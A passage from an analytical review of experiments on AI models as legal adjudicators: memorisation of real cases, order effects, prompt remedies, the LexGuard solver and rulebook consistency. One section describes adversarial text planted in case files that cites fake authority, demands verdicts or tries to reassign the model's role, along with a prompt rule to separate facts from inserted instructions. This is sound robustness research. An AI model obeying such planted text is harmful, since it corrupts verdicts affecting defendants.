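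Invented cases avoid the problem of dates. Servantez and colleagues use a program that generates bankruptcy problems from templates, so it can produce new cases indefinitely. In tax law, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) builds a new synthetic test set modeled on an existing one, SARA, because the researchers suspected that models had seen SARA in training. They checked this with a multiple-choice quiz in which the model must pick the option that matches the published dataset. They scored the quiz with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and varied the position of the right option, since models tend to prefer certain positions. A model that can pick out the published wording has probably seen it, though that doesn't show that it remembers the answer to the case.

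Klerman and Spamann invented a car accident case for federal judges, but they published it in a 2022 article, along with an account of which state's law should apply. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may have been trained on that article or on discussions of it, so their perfect scores when Posner and Saran tested them may be partly due to memory. Changing the states and the facts of the accident would be an easy way to check.

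### Changing the decisive fact in a famous case

A material edit to a case that the model certainly knows can show that it is recalling the outcome. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the US Supreme Court overturned Clarence Gideon's conviction because a Florida court had refused to give him a lawyer. Suppose the file is edited so that the trial court appoints a lawyer, who defends Gideon competently throughout the trial. The reason for overturning the conviction is then gone, so the right decision is to uphold it. The table shows how three kinds of model would answer, assuming that each judges correctly when it isn't relying on memory.

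| File | Judges the facts | Recalls the case by its name | Recalls the case by its facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gideon, refused a lawyer | Overturn | Overturn | Overturn |
| Gideon, given a lawyer | Uphold | Overturn | Overturn |
| New name, refused a lawyer | Overturn | Overturn | Overturn |
| New name, given a lawyer | Uphold | Uphold | Overturn |

A tester cannot distinguish the three models by their answers to the unedited case. The model in the last column gives the same answers as one that ignores whether the defendant had a lawyer, so the tester also needs an invented case that depends on the same point. If the model's answer changes with the presence of a lawyer in the invented case but not in Gideon's, recall is the likely explanation.

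Judges are supposed to know precedents, and the test has to allow for that. Today a court would overturn the conviction of anyone in Gideon's position because of Gideon's case, and a model that does the same is applying the law. The model makes a mistake when it keeps the old outcome even though the case file no longer supports it.

Knowledge of past cases can even prevent errors. Another part of Demir's study used 1,670 questions that left out the correct holding but let the models answer that none of the options was right. The six models that write text still chose a wrong holding in many of these questions, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the most knowledge of case law, to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, which had the least.

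Researchers do not seem to have run the decisive-fact test on landmark judgments. The war-crimes experiment came closest by varying the precedent in a real appeal. GPT-4o's decisions changed with the precedent, so the model cannot simply have been repeating the tribunal's decision.

### Which experiments are exposed?

Most of the experiments on AI legal judgment began with real cases, and the researchers protected them from recall to very different degrees.

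| Experiment | Cases | What the researchers did | Evidence on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | 500 US appeals | Changed party names, summarised the facts | Models sided with the court in 46% to 54% of runs |
| Suttle and Lillis | 15 appeals from three countries | Summarised the cases in the same way | Large models favored the real winner about half the time |
| Posner and Saran, war crimes | One real appeal | Varied the precedent and the defendant's portrayal | Decisions followed the precedent |
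| Hu and colleagues, sentencing | 1,100 Chinese judgments | Added details to the real facts | Sentences missed the real ones by 65 months on average |
| Fluri and colleagues, bail | 1,560 Florida defendants | Gave seven facts and no names | Little for a model to recognise |
| Ng and colleagues | 40 US Supreme Court cases | Kept the names, cut sentences that revealed the outcome | Models matched the Court less than half the time |

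The American appeals give a rough upper limit on how many outcomes GPT-4o remembered. It agreed with the court in 53.9% of its runs, which by the formula above corresponds to remembering about 8% of the outcomes and guessing the rest. With sampling error, the figure could be as high as about 16%. This assumes that GPT-4o would match the court half the time when it didn't remember the outcome. If the summaries tilted it towards the losing side, it could have remembered more outcomes and still had the same score.

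Suttle and Lillis's data allow a better check, because they always label the real winner as the first party. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently favored one side in 13 of the 15 appeals, Gemini 3 Pro in 12 and GPT-5.1 in 11. The favored side was the real winner in 17 of these 36 instances, about what chance would give. The comparison between countries also suggests that the models weren't repeating remembered outcomes, since that should have made them harder to persuade on the American appeals, and they were easier to persuade.

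Memory is harder to rule out for other results. Sadhu and colleagues' best model, Qwen3-8B, matched the European Court of Human Rights in 88.9% of a small set of real cases. That could reflect sound judgment, memory, or facts that the Court had written with the result in mind, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. Arbel and Hoffman's contract questions came from disputes that courts had already resolved, some of them well known to American law students. A model's confidence in one reading of a clause might therefore come partly from training on the judgment. If so, it would be circular for a court to cite that confidence as independent evidence of what the words ordinarily mean.

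## Do reasoning and structured prompts make verdicts more stable?

Instructions alone have not reliably made verdicts more stable. Telling a model to think harder, or to work through the law in steps, helped some models, did nothing for others and made a few worse. Using a separate program to apply the legal rules and training a model further on its own contradictions have both worked better, but many contradictory answers remained.

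### Telling the model to be careful

Bessis and colleagues tried three alternative sets of instructions on the Polish criminal cases, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated defendants as guiltier when the incriminating evidence came last. The baseline instructions called the model a "helpful assistant". The first alternative cast it as an impartial legal expert, the second told it to take its time and reason thoroughly, and the third told it to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case. With the baseline instructions, the order effect was about 1.5 points on the ten-point scale for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. The table shows how much each alternative changed it.

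| Instructions | Change in GPT-4o's order effect | Change in GPT-5.2's order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Legal expert | −0.19 (p = 0.075) | +0.03 (p = 0.62) |
| Reason thoroughly | −0.32 (p = 0.003) | +0.07 (p = 0.28) |
| Be ready to justify | −0.16 (p = 0.12) | +0.39 (p < 0.0001) |

Only two of the six changes are statistically significant. Telling GPT-4o to reason thoroughly reduced its order effect by about a fifth, while telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled its order effect. None of the instructions reliably stopped GPT-4o from rating defendants as guiltier after it had given a preliminary rating. For GPT-5.2, the expert and justification instructions increased the effect of giving a preliminary rating by 0.16 and 0.23 points, respectively.

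These instructions had little chance to work because both models had to answer with only a number. GPT-4o does not reason privately before it answers, so it could not do the thorough reasoning that the prompt asked for, and neither model ever had to produce the justification. Bessis and colleagues deliberately left out step-by-step reasoning because a written analysis might contain an early view on guilt and so act like the preliminary rating they were studying. Their results therefore count against adding a sentence of encouragement to a prompt, but are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

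### Restating the question first

In the forecasting part of their 2023 study, Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 give the same answer to differently worded questions. The questions were about future events, not law, such as whether Cavendish bananas would make up less than half of the world's banana exports by 2035. They told the models to rewrite each question in a standard form and then answer the rewritten version. If every wording led to the same standard form, the answers would match.

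They also tried a prompt aimed at a different fault, that a model's probabilities for an event happening and not happening may not add up to 100%. It told the model to write down the opposite question and answer both together. The table shows how often a model's forecasts for different wordings of the same question were more than 20 percentage points apart.

| Instructions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
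|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Rewrite the question in a standard form | 37.5% | 14.4% |
| Answer the opposite question too | 41.3% | 17.3% |

Having the models rewrite each question in a standard form did not help. They produced different standard forms for different wordings, and Fluri and colleagues think the extra instructions may have confused them. GPT-4 had large disagreements on two more of the 104 questions, so the experiment shows no improvement but does not show real harm.

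The prompt about opposite questions cut GPT-4's rate of large contradictions between a question and its opposite from 10.9% to 2.9%. But it also made GPT-4 slightly less consistent across wordings. Fluri and colleagues treat this as a small piece of evidence that improving one kind of consistency does not necessarily improve others. If that holds in law, a court that got its AI adjudicator to ignore defendants' names could not assume that the adjudicator would also ignore the order of the evidence. The researchers tried few prompts, however, and thought a better one might exist.

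### Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples

The models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested on American appeals reasoned step by step before every verdict and still contradicted themselves, but the experiment had no version without reasoning to compare them with. Chen and colleagues made that comparison with GPT-5.2 on Chinese criminal cases. They had the model list the articles of the Criminal Law that applied to a case, then added misleading text to the file and asked again. The text cited an invented authority, demanded a particular verdict, tried to give the model a new role or imitated the format of a finished answer. The facts did not change, so the list should have stayed the same.

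The step-by-step prompt instructed GPT-5.2 to identify the legal question, list the provisions that might apply, match each element of those provisions to a fact, and rule out similar provisions whose elements were missing. It also instructed the model to keep the facts separate from any instructions slipped into the case file. Another prompt replaced these steps with worked examples of separating facts from inserted instructions. The table compares both prompts with plain GPT-5.2 and with LexGuard, a system Chen and colleagues built around the same model.

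| System | Same list after misleading text | Change score after material edits | Exactly right list after material edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-5.2 | 0.057 | 0.743 | 0.691 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.040 | 0.750 | 0.708 |
| Worked examples | 0.074 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| LexGuard | 0.260 | 0.835 | 0.770 |

Neither prompt made a clear difference to the invariance score, shown in the first column. LexGuard's results cover about 270 pairs of files, and if the other systems were tested on as many, the standard error of each prompt's score would be between 1 and 2 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning probably did no harm, but it did not help, even though its prompt included a warning about this trick.

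All four invariance scores are low partly because the measure is strict. A model gets credit only if its whole list of cited articles stays the same, and the judgments in these collections cite about five articles each. A theft judgment may cite the article on theft and general articles on illegal proceeds, repeat offending and confession, and dropping any one of them counts as a change. If a model independently kept each of five articles 56% of the time and added none, the whole list would stay the same in $0.56^5$, or about 5.5%, of cases, which is close to plain GPT-5.2's score. Under the same assumptions, LexGuard's 26% corresponds to keeping each article about 76% of the time.

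Run-to-run variation could also account for some of the changes, because Chen and colleagues do not define a re-run baseline. The misleading text was adversarial, so the scores do not measure how often an ordinary paraphrase would change the list. The closest thing to a paraphrase test is a set of 65 files in which the researchers changed how the facts were expressed, but about 27 of those also contained a change that altered the correct answer.

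In another test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between easily confused provisions. The worked examples reduced the share of cases in which it missed an applicable article from 39.4% to 35.3%, but raised the share in which it chose a wrong but similar one from 6.4% to 7.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the examples made the model more willing to choose an article but no better at telling similar ones apart. Step-by-step reasoning increased the share of cases with a missed article to 42.2%.

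### Handing the rules to a solver

LexGuard gives part of the decision to a *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. Before any case arrives, language models translate the statutes into conditions of the form

$$\text{ArticleGuard}(a, x) \wedge \text{ClauseGuard}(c, x) \Rightarrow \text{Penalty}(c, x).$$

If a case falls within the general scope of an article and meets the detailed requirements of one of its clauses, the penalty must lie within that clause's range. For Daniel Reed's theft, the article would require that he took someone else's property, and the clause would require that the property was worth less than $1,000. Automatic checks then look for badly formed or contradictory rules and test whether known cases trigger the right ones.

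A prosecution agent and a defence agent, both built on a language model, read the same case file and each propose facts and articles of law. The system groups similar articles and has the agents argue over which one applies. It then converts the facts into a fixed set of fields, and the solver discards every article whose conditions the fields do not meet. If the two sides' proposals conflict, the solver identifies the conflicting conditions and the system goes back to the file. Each case takes about ten calls to the language model and just under two minutes, and costs about eight cents.

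The published example is the case of Gong Qiang, who sold two grams of methamphetamine for 1,000 yuan. The solver checks the penalty clauses for drug trafficking from the most severe down. It rejects the clauses for large quantities, medium quantities, and small quantities with serious circumstances. It then accepts the clause for a small quantity without serious circumstances, which allows at most three years in prison. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of the system gave the same defendant two years, while the court had given him 14 months. The solver can determine the lawful range but not the right sentence within it.

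This design guarantees invariance only for the last step. If $E$ is the conversion of the file into fields and $S$ is the solver, the system computes $f(x) = S(E(x))$. The conditions don't include the defendant's gender or wealth, so an irrelevant edit cannot change the applicable articles as long as $E$ returns the same fields. But language models carry out $E$, so an irrelevant edit could still change the fields. The standard form failed for the same reason in the forecasting experiment, where different wordings led to different standard forms.

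The Gong example contains what look like errors of this kind. The published case file records that police arrested him and that he confessed, but both agents reported that he had turned himself in. The file also mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, which the agents treated as convictions. The solver then confirmed that the rules on voluntary surrender and on repeat offenders both applied. Its logic was correct given those facts, but the facts were wrong unless the original Chinese judgment included more than the published version.

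The solver seems to have been the most useful part. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the F1 score for identifying the specific offence fell from 0.79 to 0.61, below the 0.70 from a single call to plain GPT-5.2. Removing the debate over similar articles reduced the score to 0.67, and removing the defence agent reduced it to 0.70. The printed instructions for the defence agent tell it to choose articles that support the prosecution, which may be a misprint. In the study's main comparison, however, plain GPT-5.2 scored 0.76 on the same collection of cases, so LexGuard's lead is either 9 points or 3, depending on which run is used.

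LexGuard's lead on material edits is also less certain than it looks. Under the formula Chen and colleagues give, any change raises the change score, whether right or wrong, but their appendix describes the score as an average over cases where the answer should change. The table's last column is easier to interpret because it counts only exact matches with the new correct list. In that column, LexGuard leads plain GPT-5.2 by 8 points instead of 9.

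A breakdown by type of edit shows that LexGuard returned a usable answer for only 261 of 296 files, and its average scores leave out the other 35. Its overall score for matching the correct articles was 0.81, compared with 0.72 for plain GPT-5.2. If the 35 missing answers counted as zero, LexGuard's score would fall to about 0.71, and its advantage would disappear unless the plain model also failed to answer some files.

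The invariance result is better supported. LexGuard kept the same list in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the type of misleading text, which is consistent with the overall figure of 26%. Other figures conflict with the breakdown by type. Chen and colleagues report that LexGuard was exactly right both before and after the misleading text in 15.7% of cases, but in the breakdown it was exactly right beforehand in at most 11.4%. LexGuard's lists were more stable than the plain model's, but on real judgments most of them were already wrong before the misleading text was added.

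### One rule among fifty-seven

LexGuard's solver checks each provision separately, while a language model that reads a whole statute book has to apply many rules at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model applies a rule the same way on its own and within a longer rulebook. The models had to decide whether a chatbot's reply broke any of 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's chatbots should behave. These rules are not statutes, and many concern style, such as "Be warm".

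In one scenario, a person who feels slightly drunk asks a chatbot whether to take over from a much drunker driver, and the chatbot urges them to do it at once. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, judged the reply a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illicit behavior. When given all 57 rules, it judged that the reply encouraged safety and broke none of them.

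If breaking any one rule counts as breaking the rulebook, the overall verdict should equal the most severe verdict on any single rule. Scoring "yes" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, a consistent model satisfies

$$Y_C(s) = \max_i Y_{c_i}(s),$$

where $Y_C(s)$ is its verdict on scenario $s$ under the whole rulebook and $Y_{c_i}(s)$ is its verdict under rule $i$ alone. Six models judged 500 scenarios five times each. With two rules, they broke this equation in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios, and with all 57 in 40% to 80%.

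Some of that growth occurs because more rules create more chances for error. If a model wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its separate judgments, it will report at least one false violation 2% of the time across two rules and 44% of the time across 57. Occasional errors in the separate judgments could therefore produce a large gap between the two procedures. They can't explain the researchers' other main finding, however. Between 65% and 79% of the rules, depending on the model, had a significantly different violation rate inside the rulebook, and in almost every case the model was more lenient there.

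Leniency can be correct, because lawyers read a provision in light of the rest of the statute, and a code may contain a defence that excuses what one section forbids. Liao and colleagues accept this, but argue that the people who write the rules should state such interactions rather than leave them to a model's unstated reasoning. Their separate judgments included any other rule that the tested rule expressly mentioned, so the leniency must have come from connections that nobody had written down.

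The first of the three remedies tried was a structured prompt, which required the model to record a verdict on every rule before giving its overall verdict. Under a plain prompt, which asked only whether the reply broke the rulebook, Olmo-3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B usually went through all the rules but sometimes focused on one and neglected the rest, while Gemma-4-31B checked the rules it rated most likely to have been broken. The structured prompt made Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna more consistent, but made Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5 less consistent.

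Under the stricter prompt, the overall verdict almost always agreed with the list of verdicts the model had just written. But the verdicts on that list differed from those the model gave when asked about the same rules in isolation. A lawyer reading only the checklist would not see this inconsistency, so orderly legal reasoning is weak evidence that the model would reach the same result if the question came in a different form.

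Further training worked better. Liao and colleagues had Gemma judge each rule separately, calculated the overall verdict those answers implied, and used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its verdict on the whole rulebook matched. On new scenarios, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of the overall verdicts but only 3.7% of the verdicts on single rules, and the model's written reasoning became about a third longer.

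The model was trained to match its own earlier judgments, not the correct answers. Liao and colleagues point out that they could equally have trained it to judge single rules as leniently as it judged the whole rulebook, which would also have made it more consistent. With a criminal code, the training they used would lead to more convictions and the alternative to more acquittals, and a consistency score could not show which was right.

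The third remedy was to rewrite the rules without changing the model. One program proposed clearer wording while another searched for scenarios that were still ambiguous. With the two best rewritten rulebooks, 17.8% and 21.4% of the scenarios went from inconsistent to consistent, while about 4% went from consistent to inconsistent. Both rulebooks added an explicit ranking of the rules and exemptions from some of them. A ranking does not help every model, however. When the researchers restored the Model Spec's original five levels of authority, three models became more consistent, two became less so and one did not change significantly. A court can't rewrite the statutes it applies, but an arbitration body that drafts its own rules could revise them this way.

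### Do models trained to reason do better?

Newer models are more stable in some tests, but it is hard to credit this to reasoning because they also differ from their predecessors in size and training data. GPT-5.2's order effect was about a quarter of GPT-4o's, and GPT-5 applied the correct state's law every time in the car-accident experiment. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's comparison favored o1, which reasons at length, over GPT-4o, but it has the same limitation.

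A cleaner comparison keeps the model the same and varies how much it reasons. Suttle and Lillis did this when they tested how easily advocates could sway AI judges, and only one of the differences they found was significant. Reasoning models can still be distracted, as o3 was by irrelevant facts in bankruptcy plans. In the rulebook study, all six models were inconsistent in a large share of scenarios. The models date from 2025 and 2026, and one of them, Olmo-3-32B-Think, was explicitly trained to reason.

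Reasoning has two effects on stability that may partly cancel out. It can help the model identify a detail as legally irrelevant, but it also produces a longer text, in which a small early difference can change the rest of the analysis. For difficult appeals in which both outcomes are defensible, the second effect may be larger. No experiment on legal verdicts has measured the two separately.

Courts could instead use the extra computing time to run each case several times. Fluri and colleagues note that averaging several outputs makes a model more consistent with itself. For example, if an adjudicator convicts Reed in 60% of runs, two runs of his file will give different verdicts 48% of the time. If the court ran the file 21 times, adopted the majority verdict, and then repeated the whole process, the two majority verdicts would differ 29% of the time.

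Repetition does much less to reduce bias. The same adjudicator convicts Marcus Hill in 80% of runs on an otherwise identical file. With majority verdicts, it would convict Reed 83% of the time and Hill almost always, so the gap between them would shrink only from 20 points to 17. A court could see that Reed's case was closer than Hill's by looking at the 21 separate verdicts as well as the majority.

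### Steady or merely rigid?

A system can also become more stable by considering fewer facts, so Chen and colleagues also tested material edits. On the files it answered, LexGuard responded to material edits about as well as plain GPT-5.2 or better, so its greater stability did not come from giving the same answer to everything. Liao and colleagues checked for a similar shortcut in their trained model and found that it still used all three verdicts, "yes", "no" and "unsure".

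LexGuard is rigid in a different way, because its solver receives only the fields that the designers chose. If there is no field for motive, the solver cannot take into account that Reed sold the laptop to pay for his daughter's medical treatment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system covers only statutes and cannot fully represent deliberately open-ended provisions. Judges have the most discretion over those provisions, and even without a solver, models such as GPT-5 already tend to apply rules strictly. Santosh and colleagues met a milder form of the problem when they trained models to ignore which state a human-rights case concerned, because some of the suppressed information may have been useful.

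Designers must also decide how the system handles unclear files. LexGuard instructs the language model to pick the most reasonable default when information is missing, and to choose conservatively and leniently for fields that affect severity, such as the quantity of drugs. If a police report on a methamphetamine sale left the amount vague, the system would probably record a small quantity, and the maximum sentence would be three years. For ten grams or more, the minimum would be seven years. A lenient default fits the principle that doubt should favor the accused, and it would apply equally to every defendant regardless of name. But the system would score perfectly on an invariance test for this even if a judge reading the same report would have adjourned the case to have the drugs weighed.
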